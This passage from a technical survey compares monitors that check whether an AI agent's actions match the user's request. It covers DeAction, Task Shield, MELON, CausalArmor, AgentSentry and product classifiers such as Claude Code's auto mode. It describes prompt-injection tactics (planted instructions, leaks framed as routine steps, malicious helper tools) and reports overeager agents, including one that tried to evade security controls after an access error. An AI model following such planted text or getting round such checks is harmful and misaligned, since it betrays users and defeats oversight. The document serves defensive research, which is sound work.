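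The researchers compared DeAction with adapted versions of two earlier methods, using GPT-5.1 Thinking as the judge in each. One was the part of Task Shield that checks the agent's actions. The other, InferAct, infers the agent's apparent task from its behaviour and compares that with the real request. The false-positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
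|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | 76.8% | 89.9% | about 7% |
| Task Shield, action check only | 73.6% | 61.3% | about 37% |
| InferAct | 70.1% | 56.0% | about 44% |

The three detectors caught similar shares of misaligned actions, but Task Shield and InferAct flagged many more legitimate actions by mistake. Across four judge models, Task Shield's precision ranged from 51% to 61%. Almost half of the actions in MisActBench are misaligned, so these precision figures would be lower in ordinary use, where misaligned actions are rarer.

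DeAction caught hijacks most often, detecting 90% of actions that followed malicious instructions, compared with 74% of harmful mistakes and 68% of irrelevant actions. Planted instructions often leave visible clues that an agent's own mistakes do not.

In tests on live agents with 50 high-risk tasks containing planted instructions, DeAction also cut the attack success rate from 60% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 42% to 4% for OpenAI's computer-use agent, and from 32% to 2% for the open model OpenCUA-72B. Task Shield's action check reduced OpenCUA-72B's rate only to 22%. On tasks without attacks, the completion rate with DeAction stayed within about two percentage points of the published scores for two agents and was almost five points higher for the third.

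The detector still flagged 15.9% of steps on ordinary tasks, close to the 17.8% it flagged on attacked ones. Some of the flags on ordinary tasks may have caught real mistakes by the agents, but many could have been false alarms that did little damage because the agent could try again. The same rate would be much more disruptive if an operator blocked flagged actions outright or sent each one to a person.

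### What the judge reads

Suppose the mail assistant, while listing deadlines, proposes to open a shared spreadsheet. A judge that sees only the request and the action can't tell whether this is necessary. If it can also read the email saying that the dates are in the spreadsheet, the step makes sense. But access to the mail also exposes the judge to any text an attacker has put there, which can make a malicious action look legitimate.

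Ning and colleagues tested how much of the history the judge needs, using 566 actions from their benchmark. The judge always saw the current screen. Detection was worst when the history contained only the earlier actions, better when it also included the earlier screenshots, and best when it contained a one-sentence summary of each step and its visible result. Summaries averaged 41 tokens each, compared with more than 1,000 for a screenshot, and the judge needed 11 seconds per step with summaries instead of 18 with screenshots.

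Context did not fully protect the judge from injected instructions. DeAction's errors included cases where well-disguised instructions deceived both the fast check and the later search for injections, even though the judge's prompt warned it not to trust instructions on the screen. Yao and colleagues saw a similar failure with news articles, where a second model followed the same planted note as the first.

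AlignmentCheck's judge sees only the user's request and the agent's actions, so an attacker has fewer ways to influence it. Planted text reaches the judge only if the agent copies it into an action, such as the body of an email. But the request and actions often don't show why the agent needed a step, so the judge may flag a legitimate one.

A judge can also receive tool outputs with the relevant passages marked. In *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the agent predicts at each step which tools it might plausibly use next. If it then proposes a different tool, ActGuard searches earlier tool outputs for the passages that led to that choice. If it proposes a predicted tool, ActGuard looks for the source of the action's arguments, such as an address or a link. The judge reads the request, the action and the earlier outputs, with these passages and their neighbours marked. ActGuard masks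 only what the judge confirms as malicious, and the agent proposes its action again.

ActGuard's developers report attack success rates comparable to those of the best existing defences, with task completion close to its level without attacks. The judge still reads the attacker's text, but it answers a more specific question. The search has already linked the bad sentence to the action, so the judge no longer has to find that sentence in a long history.

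### Why a separate judge may notice more

A model that has to finish a task may treat a harmful step as part of the job. Rahman and Kim (2026) studied this in *The Framing Gap*, using a small laboratory setup in which an agent summarised a web page while holding a fake secret. Its instructions allowed it to send the secret to only one trusted address. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, never leaked the secret in response to ten kinds of openly worded attack. When the planted text presented the same leak as a routine technical step, it complied in 40% of trials in one run and 32% in another.

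The researchers then gave the pages to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model than the one that had followed the attacks, and asked only whether each page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 attack pages that used this approach and none of the clean pages.

The judge had a list of behaviours to look for and the acting model did not, so this result is weaker evidence for separating judging from acting than it first appears. When Rahman and Kim gave GPT-4o an equivalent list as part of its confidentiality rules, its leaks fell from 31.9% of trials to none in 120. Much of the judge's advantage may therefore have come from the list. GPT-4o's improvement depended, however, on a clause that banned sending the secret "in any form". Without that clause, it leaked in 39 of 80 trials.

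The judge in this experiment saw the page but not the proposed action or the user's request, so it was detecting planted text rather than judging intent. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that its perfect score is an upper limit, because they wrote its prompt for exactly this kind of attack. A general intent check, without a prompt tailored to the attack, has to work out what the user's task requires to recognise that sending a secret is unnecessary.

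### Steps that nobody named

Users rarely spell out every step. Someone who asks an assistant to book a meeting room has not explicitly asked it to check which rooms are free, but the booking depends on that check. Task Shield uses graded scores to account for such unstated steps, and the check would score highly. If the user asks the assistant to share the project budget, a search through recent files gets a medium score because it is a sensible attempt but might not find the budget.

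MisActBench's annotators followed a similar rule. They labeled navigation, setup, error recovery and final checks as aligned, and were to prefer that label for any action that could plausibly support the user's goal. Judges therefore score better on the benchmark when they give the agent the benefit of the doubt. In some of DeAction's mistakes, the judge interpreted relevance to the task too narrowly.

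A judge should be stricter when an action could do more harm. An unnecessary file search wastes a few seconds, while an unnecessary payment may be irreversible. Task Shield applies the same threshold of zero to both. Ning and colleagues' condition about undesired consequences works better because it lets a judge reject a risky action even when it has some connection to the task.

### Requests that delegate

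Sometimes a user asks an agent to take its tasks from text that someone else wrote. If a user says "do what the email asks", the agent should follow the email's instructions. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to complete the tasks on a to-do list. The list, which comes from a tool output, contains a bill to pay and groceries to buy, and these items become the agent's concrete tasks. Task Shield would accept both because they contribute to the user's request.

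It would probably also accept an item that an attacker added. Paying a false invoice contributes to "complete my to-do list" just as directly as paying a real one. The framework of Siu and colleagues has the same gap. It accepts an outside instruction whenever the resulting action serves the user's objective, so the false invoice may not count as an injection under their definition.

An intent check can still enforce the limits of what the user delegated. A user who asks an agent to follow a recipe has accepted the recipe's oven temperature but has not agreed to let the agent email their contacts. To judge actions within those limits, the check needs information that the request does not contain, such as who can edit a to-do list or whether the user has paid a supplier before.

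### Vague requests and the terminal benchmark

A vague request creates a similar problem even without explicit delegation. The agent has to fill in missing details from what it reads, so a monitor that blocks every outside instruction will also keep the agent from doing the task. *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this conflict for terminal agents, which run commands on a computer.

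The benchmark adapts 89 existing tasks, each with a detailed request. It removes information the agent needs from the request and puts it back as a cue where the agent would naturally look, such as in a code comment or the output of a command. Beside the cue is a distractor, a plausible but unnecessary instruction. In one task, the user wants to recover missing records from a database. The cue identifies a corrupted log file and gives the expected number of records, while the distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file. The distractors are harmless, so the benchmark measures whether agents can tell relevant instructions from irrelevant ones, not whether they recognise malicious ones.

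The benchmark's task alignment score, T, is the product of two measures, cue utilisation (U) and distraction resistance (R). U is the share of runs in which the agent solves the task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it can solve with the full request. R is the share of runs in which the agent sees the distractor and does not carry it out. An agent that obeys everything gets a low R and one that ignores everything gets a low U, so T is low for both.

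GPT-5.5 used the most cues of the ten agents (85%) but resisted only 27% of distractors, for a score of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 used 77% of cues and resisted 94% of distractors, for a score of 72%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9%. When agents failed, they usually completed both the user's task and the distractor. They were also more likely to follow distractors that resembled the task. MiniMax-M2.7, for example, resisted 88% of unrelated distractors but 50% of those written to suit the task.

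Mavali and colleagues then added six defences against prompt injection to three of the agents. All six reduced how many distractors the agents carried out, but most also removed or suppressed the cues. On GPT-5.4 mini, SIC, a defence that rewrites tool outputs to remove instructions, cut the share of distractors carried out from 65% to 3%, but task completion also fell from 36% to 1%.

Task Shield did much better on the same model, cutting the share of distractors carried out to 7% with hardly any change in task completion, at 33%. This is the strongest evidence that comparing instructions with the user's goal can separate useful text from irrelevant text when both appear in the same place. But the result did not hold for MiniMax-M2.7 or Qwen-3.6. The researchers attribute this to the judge, because in their setup each agent's own model decided which instructions were relevant.

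A stronger judge might help, though the available evidence comes from an easier test. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Jia and colleagues protected a GPT-4o agent with three different judges. Even the weakest, GPT-3.5-turbo, reduced attack success from 92.38% to 4.76%. Mavali and colleagues point out that such security benchmarks don't usually require an agent to rely on instructions it finds while working. A judge can then do well by rejecting nearly all of those instructions, but this approach would be useless in the terminal tasks.

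### On the right topic, for the wrong purpose

The closer a harmful action is to the user's task, the more the judge depends on details. If the user asks for an email to Alice and the agent addresses it to Bob, the judge should score the call 0 under Task Shield's instructions because its arguments don't match the request. That works because the user named Alice. If the user had only asked the agent to confirm the meeting, the judge couldn't tell from the request which recipient was right.

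PromptSleuth can lose the detail even when the user supplies it. Its developers give the example of booking the cheapest hotel and the most expensive one. Both can become "book hotel" in a summary of a few words, and comparing the summaries then reveals no problem. The developers suggest a more precise system prompt, but whoever writes that prompt can't anticipate every choice a user might care about.

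An action can also serve the right goal by means the user never approved. Mavali and colleagues describe a case OpenAI reported from its own use of coding agents. An agent working on a legitimate task received an "access denied" error and tried to get around the security controls instead of looking for another way to do the work. A judge that checked only whether the action advanced the task could have approved it. To reject the action, the judge would have had to treat the error message as a limit on what the agent was allowed to do, even though that message reached the agent as tool output, as an attacker's text would.

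## Request checks in deployed products, and how human reviewers compare

Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all offer intent checks for agents. Each check tests whether a proposed action serves the user's request, but the companies give their judges different parts of the run. A judge that sees more of the run can recognise more legitimate steps, but planted text can also reach it in more ways.

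| Product | What the judge reads | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | The user's goal and metadata about the action, but no web content | Chrome blocks the action and the agent plans again |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but no tool outputs | Claude Code blocks the action and the agent looks for another way |
| OpenAI's Guardrails check | The user's goal and either a tool call or a tool output | The check raises an alarm in the developer's application |
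| Microsoft's Task Adherence | Tool definitions and all messages from the user, agent and tools | The developer chooses to log, block or escalate |

### Chrome, Guardrails and Task Adherence

Google's Chrome browser has a Gemini-based agent that clicks, types and moves between websites for the user. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, which reviews each action after the agent has planned it. If the critic vetoes an action, it gives the agent feedback for a new plan. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

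The critic reads no web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Parker accepts that this gives it less context, but argues that approving or rejecting an action is simpler than planning one. As with AlignmentCheck, planted text might still reach the critic if the agent copied it into the proposed action. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, lists the critic among the protections for auto browse, Chrome's feature for automating tasks. Neither post gives a recall or a false-positive rate, so the case for the critic is based on its design.

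OpenAI's Guardrails is a set of checks that developers can add to their applications. The check described in *Prompt Injection Detection* runs before and after a tool call. Before the call, a model compares it with the user's goal and flags a mismatch, such as a bank transfer when the user asked about the weather in Tokyo. After the call, the model compares the tool's output with the goal and flags unrelated content, such as bank details in a weather report. This second check exposes the model to any text an attacker has planted in the output.

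OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic traces, half of them misaligned. With GPT-4.1 mini, the default judge, the AUROC was 0.993, and recall was 98.6% at a 1% false-positive rate. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano had an AUROC of 0.943, but its recall at that false-positive rate was zero. The published examples are easy. In one, the user asks for a meeting with a colleague, and the agent also looks up the user's bank accounts. An injected task that resembled the user's own would be a harder test. The check adds a median of 1.5 seconds with the default judge and 4 seconds with GPT-5.

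Of the products covered here, Microsoft's Task Adherence gives its judge the most text. The judge receives the whole conversation, up to 100,000 characters, including tool outputs and any text planted in them. *Keeping Agents on Track* (katelynrothney, 2025) announced the feature in October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) still listed it as a preview in April 2026.

Microsoft's Task Adherence check returns a yes or no, with a reason when it detects a risk. In one example in the documentation, a user asks the agent to write an email to a client, and the agent prepares to send it. The check flags the tool call because the user asked only for the text. This is a finer distinction than the one between weather and bank transfers, but the documentation gives no accuracy figures.

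### How auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands. It originally asked the user to approve most of these actions. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a classifier makes most of the decisions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the classifier reviews. Fixed rules let the agent read and search files without review. The agent can also edit files inside the project without review, because the user can inspect those changes later. Shell commands, web requests, external tools and most other actions go to the classifier, unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows them.

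The classifier has two stages. In the first, a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) reads the transcript and answers with a single token, block or allow. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage. If an action is flagged, the model reads the same transcript again and reasons step by step before it decides. The second stage can only clear actions the first one flagged, so it reduces false alarms but cannot catch a dangerous action the first stage allowed.

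Anthropic removes both the agent's own prose and the tool outputs from the transcript its classifier checks. The agent might argue that a risky step is safe or that the user has already agreed to it, and planted text usually arrives in tool outputs. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives that file, but it can still detect that the user did not ask to send passwords anywhere.

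Because the classifier isn't given the agent's prose or the tool outputs, it can't always tell where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job by number, the number might come from a search or from a guess. When Anthropic tried including the prose and outputs, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. Given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public.

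A separate probe scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic published results on three test sets. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second contained 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or a later review had flagged. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration (sending private data to an outside destination).

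| Stage | Harmless real calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is rough because it corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that somebody noticed.

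In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic reworded the classifier's instructions to try to fix this, but every change did more harm than good.

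### 1,053 people and one dangerous command

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is a large improvement for people who have switched off all prompts, but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic argues that few people review that carefully. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts.

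The August post therefore also reports a controlled study. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding session in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew that the session was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command itself never ran. Auto mode judged the same commands, and the published counts give this breakdown:

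| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Using both would have raised the total only to 89.6%. The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

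The result is good evidence that people stop reading a long series of prompts, but weaker evidence about what a developer would do at work. The testers were not handling their own code, so they had little to lose and may not have known what was normal for the project. The study measured ordinary attention rather than how well people spot problems when they are looking for them. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in these sessions, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap between them comes from a stricter standard. Because the command was clearly dangerous, the rates may not apply to subtler ones.

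People did much better in a smaller independent study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. The short sessions and plain-language descriptions of each action may have helped.

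Another group in the same study saw only the actions that a model had referred to them. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, along with three of the 11 that the tasks required. People approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time, so nearly half still went ahead even though the model had caught every one. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight. But any product that refers flagged actions to the user could have the same problem.

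Part of the problem is that some approval prompts show a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. Prompts had this flaw in 31 of those cases, and users had turned on automatic approval in 80. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kinds of action without a close look. People may pay more attention when they review a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

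### Overeager agents and hijacked ones

An overeager agent works on the user's task but goes further than the user would allow. Asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), it might delete the shared copies as well as the local ones. A hijacked agent works for someone else. Blocking the action stops both, but each needs its own evaluation. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes.

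The 17% miss rate comes entirely from overeager actions. Anthropic also analysed real sessions from May and June 2026 and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. It graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, but did not separate overeagerness from mistakes or injections. Both groups came from sessions Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have involved different work.

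The exfiltration tests are closer to an injected task, because attackers often aim to steal data. They measure whether the classifier recognises such an action, not whether planted text can make the agent attempt it. The study with 1,053 testers did not involve a hijacked agent either, but a reviewer who sees an out-of-place command is in much the same position whether an attacker or a research vendor put it there.

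Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to insert synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic studied some of the attacks and strengthened it. The 7% figure includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, but the classifier also improved on a separate set that Anthropic never received.

Only one of the published tests ran live agents against planted instructions. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator that Anthropic hired, tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With auto mode off, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models, or about two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. The test therefore shows that these models are hard to hijack with those attacks,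 but too few attacks succeeded without auto mode to measure much of what the classifier adds.

When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, ran GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. With Codex's own automatic reviewer on, 5.83% succeeded. Every model faced the same attacks, which Trajectory Labs had optimised against an older Claude model, so none of the systems faced an attacker who adapted to it. The evaluators also used their own software to connect both agents to a browser, so the tests did not include the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions.

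### Commands that hide their effects

An action can be exactly what the user asked for and still do harm. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as its classifier model, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the safe twins.

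Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox with no network access. A judge then reads a short report of what changed, and Caper keeps or undoes the result. When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper in Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the safe twins.

Harm fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%, on a broader set of 682 tasks, of which 275 contained planted instructions. The researchers did not test Caper against attackers who know about it, and they note that a malicious tool could detect the sandbox or delay its damage.

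An attacker can use the same gap by persuading the agent to run an ordinary-looking tool. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper steals the data. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this.

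### A judge or a sandbox

Willison objects more broadly to relying on a model at all. When auto mode launched, Willison (2026) argued in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that such protections are non-deterministic by nature, and preferred a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict files and network connections. After the August results, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it missed 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation of the injection results.

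Anthropic agrees that sandboxes are safe but says they need a lot of upkeep, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. It presents the classifier as one layer of defense, since an injection has to get past the probe, redirect the agent and then produce an action that the classifier accepts. Anthropic says some risk remains and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

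An intent check can also catch misuse that a sandbox allows. A mail assistant needs permission to send mail, so a hijacked one can forward the inbox without breaking any fixed rule. If the intent check also misses the forwarding, the sandbox still limits what else the attacker can reach.

Google combines the two approaches in Chrome. Besides the critic, Parker describes limits on which sites the agent can use, a scanner for injections, and confirmations before purchases, payments and messages. These layers are not fully independent, because a variant of the critic decides whether a new site is relevant enough to join the permitted set, so the site limits also depend on a model's judgement.

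Researchers found a related weakness in several AI browsers in early 2026. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, a fixed rule that stops one website from reading another's data. According to the University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, an agent with access to both sites could carry data between them, so the rule was only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. The researchers demonstrated this kind of data theft in OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and found the preconditions for it in Chrome with Gemini.

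## Re-running the model with the request or the untrusted text removed

A re-run tests whether the request caused the action, while an intent check tests whether the action fits the request. In a re-run, the monitor changes one part of the context, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the model still proposes the same action.

In the hijacked mail run, the model would still forward the inbox if the user's request were removed, but not if the stranger's email were removed. A legitimate action usually depends on the user's request. When the user has asked the assistant to send a contract to an accountant, removing the request removes the reason to send anything.

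Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, express this idea in probabilities. In a hijacked run,

P(next action | request, earlier actions, tool outputs) ≈ P(next action | tool outputs),

whereas in a clean run the left side is much larger than the right.

This approach doesn't need a judge to work out which steps a request justifies, and it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the planted text, as long as the text changes what the agent does. Asking the agent to explain itself would take less computation, but He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AttriGuard* that a hijacked model can invent a justification for a malicious action.

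### MELON's masked run

MELON checks each tool call the agent proposes before the application carries it out, using two runs of the same model. The normal run has the user's request and everything that has happened since. The masked run replaces the request with a neutral prompt to summarise a file and follow any instructions in it. The "file" is all the tool outputs so far, joined into one text.

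The neutral prompt deliberately invites the model to obey planted text, so that an injected task shows up as a tool call. Ordinary emails should produce only a summary. MELON stores every call from the masked run in a cache and compares each new call from the normal run with all of them. It writes each call as a short string, converts the string into a vector φ with an embedding model, and computes the cosine similarity:

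sim(c, h) = φ(c) · φ(h) / (|φ(c)| |φ(h)|),

where c is a call from the normal run and h is a call in the cache. MELON stops the run if any pair scores above 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients, because the message text can vary between runs. For payments, it compares the recipient and the amount.

In the mail example, both runs produce a call to forward the inbox to the same address, so MELON stops the agent. If the normal run had ignored the planted text, its calls would not have matched those of the masked run, and the user would have received the summary. A simpler monitor could raise an alarm whenever the masked run called a tool, but it would also interrupt the many runs in which an attack fails.

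Zhu and colleagues tested the other safeguards by removing them one at a time, using GPT-4o and the strongest of four attacks. With every safeguard in place, 0.95% of attacks succeeded. Deleting the request instead of replacing it raised the rate to 2.70%, because a model with no request may imitate the calls it finds in the tool outputs. Comparing only calls from the same step raised it to 1.75%, because the normal run may work on the user's task first while the masked run starts on the injected task immediately. Comparing the agent's prose as well as its calls raised it to 17.33%, because the two runs can explain the same call in different words. The threshold had much less effect, with attack success staying between 0.95% and 1.11% for every setting from 0.5 to 0.9.

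### What MELON caught and what it cost

On AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average success rate of the four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24% for GPT-4o, from 15.78% to 0.95% for o3-mini, and from 28.50% to 1.27% for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with no defence.

MELON ends the run after an alarm, so the user's task often went unfinished too. With MELON, GPT-4o's task completion rate fell from 54.05% to 32.91% under the strongest attack, and from 80.41% to 68.04% without an attack. Adding a repeat of the user's request after each tool output raised these rates to 52.46% and 76.29%.

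Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73% of them, the attacker needed the model only to write text, such as a reply that persuades the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares tool calls, so it can't detect these attacks. It would also miss a mail summary that leaves out the Friday deadline.

The second run roughly doubles the number of model calls. Running it in parallel with the first limits the delay, but *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) still found that MELON took 2.2 to 2.3 times as long as normal on tasks without attacks.

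The word "provable" in MELON's full title refers to an extension that averages the results of many masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt. If clean runs score 0.3 on average and the threshold is 0.5, the chance of a false alarm with n masked runs is at most exp(−2n(0.5 − 0.3)²), or about 0.03% for 100 runs. This bound assumes that errors are independent across runs, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same tool outputs each time. Few operators would pay for 100 extra runs per step.

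### CausalArmor's leave-one-out score

CausalArmor, which Kim and colleagues developed largely at Google, avoids most of this overhead. It checks only privileged actions, such as sending, writing or executing something. It also scores the agent's proposed action instead of generating a second one.

The score measures how much less likely the action becomes when one part of the context is missing. For an action Y, a context C and a part X,

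Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X).

CausalArmor computes this for the user's request and for each untrusted passage. In the researchers' implementation, each passage is one tool result. The table gives invented values for the forwarding call, assuming the assistant opened each email separately.

| Context | Log-probability of the forwarding call | Fall, Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −1.0 | – |
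| Without the user's request | −1.3 | 0.3 |
| Without the stranger's email | −7.0 | 6.0 |
| Without a colleague's email | −1.1 | 0.1 |

Removing the request lowers the probability of the call from about 37% to 27%. Removing the stranger's email instead lowers it to less than 0.1%, so the call depends far more on the email than on the request.

CausalArmor divides each fall by n, the number of tokens in the action, and flags a passage S if

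Δ(S)/n > Δ(request)/n − τ.

With the default τ of 0, it flags any passage that matters more than the request, and n has no effect because it divides both sides. Raising τ flags more passages.

These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so CausalArmor uses a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, as a stand-in to score all versions of the context in one batch. In tests with several stand-ins, models above 8 billion parameters identified most attacks, and those above 12 billion were nearly perfect.

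When CausalArmor flags a passage, another model rewrites it to remove instructions and keep facts, and the agent then proposes its action again. CausalArmor also blanks out the agent's reasoning from that point on, because the agent may already have accepted the planted instruction in that reasoning. Without this step, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

Kim and colleagues tested the defense on AgentDojo with three attack texts and three agents. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the defense cut the standard attack's success rate from 32.47% to 0.62%. In all nine combinations of attack text and agent, no more than 0.62% of attacks succeeded. Without an attack, tasks took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as usual, and the completion rate fell by about six or seven percentage points for the two stronger agents but rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

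Leave-one-out scores can underrate repeated information, as Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) discuss in *AttnTrace*. If two emails give the same deadline, removing either one changes little because the other remains, so both appear unimportant. Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by averaging each passage's effect over every subset of the other passages, but the number of subsets doubles with each added passage. Even an approximation built for long contexts took more than 100 seconds per case. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their score could miss influence spread over several passages, though they found that influence usually concentrates in one passage when the agent takes the harmful action.

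### AgentSentry's dry runs

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes both the request and the untrusted text. Each time a tool output arrives, it saves the session state and replays the next step under up to four conditions. The replays are dry runs, in which the model proposes actions but the application doesn't carry them out.

Two of the replays replace the user's request with a probe. The probe is a prompt to check whether the tool output contains text meant to direct the agent and, if so, to identify the passages and the action they would cause. AgentSentry cuts those passages to produce a cleaned version of the output. The replays could go as follows in the hijacked mail run.

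| What the model receives | What it proposes |
|---|---|
| User's request, original emails | Forward the inbox |
| Probe, original emails | Forward the inbox |
| Probe, cleaned emails | Nothing |
| User's request, cleaned emails | Write the summary |

Let p be the share of replays under one condition that propose a given action. The main score is

p(pending action | request, original text) − p(pending action | request, cleaned text).

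With one deterministic replay per condition, the score here is 1 − 0 = 1, so the forwarding depended on the passages that AgentSentry removed. A second score compares the two probe replays in the same way, and AgentSentry raises an alarm if both scores are positive. It can also raise an alarm when the scores shift towards the untrusted text over three consecutive tool outputs, or when the agent proposes a consequential action that the probe exposed shortly before.

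One published trace shows why the comparison has to include the user's request. A user asked for a lunch appointment, and the calendar contained planted text about forwarding email. The probe exposed the text at the first two steps, but the agent was still correctly looking up a contact and creating the event. It proposed both actions again when the text was cleaned, so AgentSentry allowed them. At the third step, the agent proposed to read the unread email. It did not propose this in the replay with cleaned text, so AgentSentry blocked the action. The agent then finished the lunch appointment.

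Like CausalArmor, AgentSentry lets the agent continue after an alarm. Under attack, the agent completed 92.3% of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office suite. When the researchers kept the detector but ended the run at each alarm, completion fell to 55.4%. No attack succeeded in either setup.

AgentSentry depends heavily on its probe. When the researchers replaced it with a weaker one, about a fifth of attacks succeeded. AgentSentry can also raise an alarm before any pending action has changed. In a hotel-booking task with a planted endorsement in the reviews, the alarm came while the agent was still making a legitimate lookup, so it showed that an instruction was present, not that the instruction had taken control. The earlier steps had counted as zeros in the trend score, so the first piece of planted text registered as a rise.

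The replays still make AgentSentry more selective. In a small test, cleaning the text whenever the probe found something stopped about as many attacks as the full method, but it disturbed 21 of 36 clean runs, while the full method disturbed six.

### How the three compare

Zhang and colleagues ran the methods on AgentDojo with the same three agents (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max) and three types of attack. Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 26% to 39%, depending on the agent. The last three rows of the table give the range across the agents. The times come from separate tests by Kim and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues.

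| | MELON | CausalArmor | AgentSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A second run of the agent's model | Log-probabilities from a stand-in model, and a model to rewrite text | Saved session states and dry runs of the agent's model |
| After an alarm | The run ends | The agent retries with rewritten text | The agent retries with cleaned text |
| Time on clean tasks | 2.2–2.3 × normal | 1.2–1.3 × normal | 2.2 × normal |
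| Attack success | 1.0–1.9% | 12.0–13.0% | 0% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 28–41% | 48–56% | 72–82% |
| Clean tasks disturbed | 14–24% | 45–66% | 2–5% |

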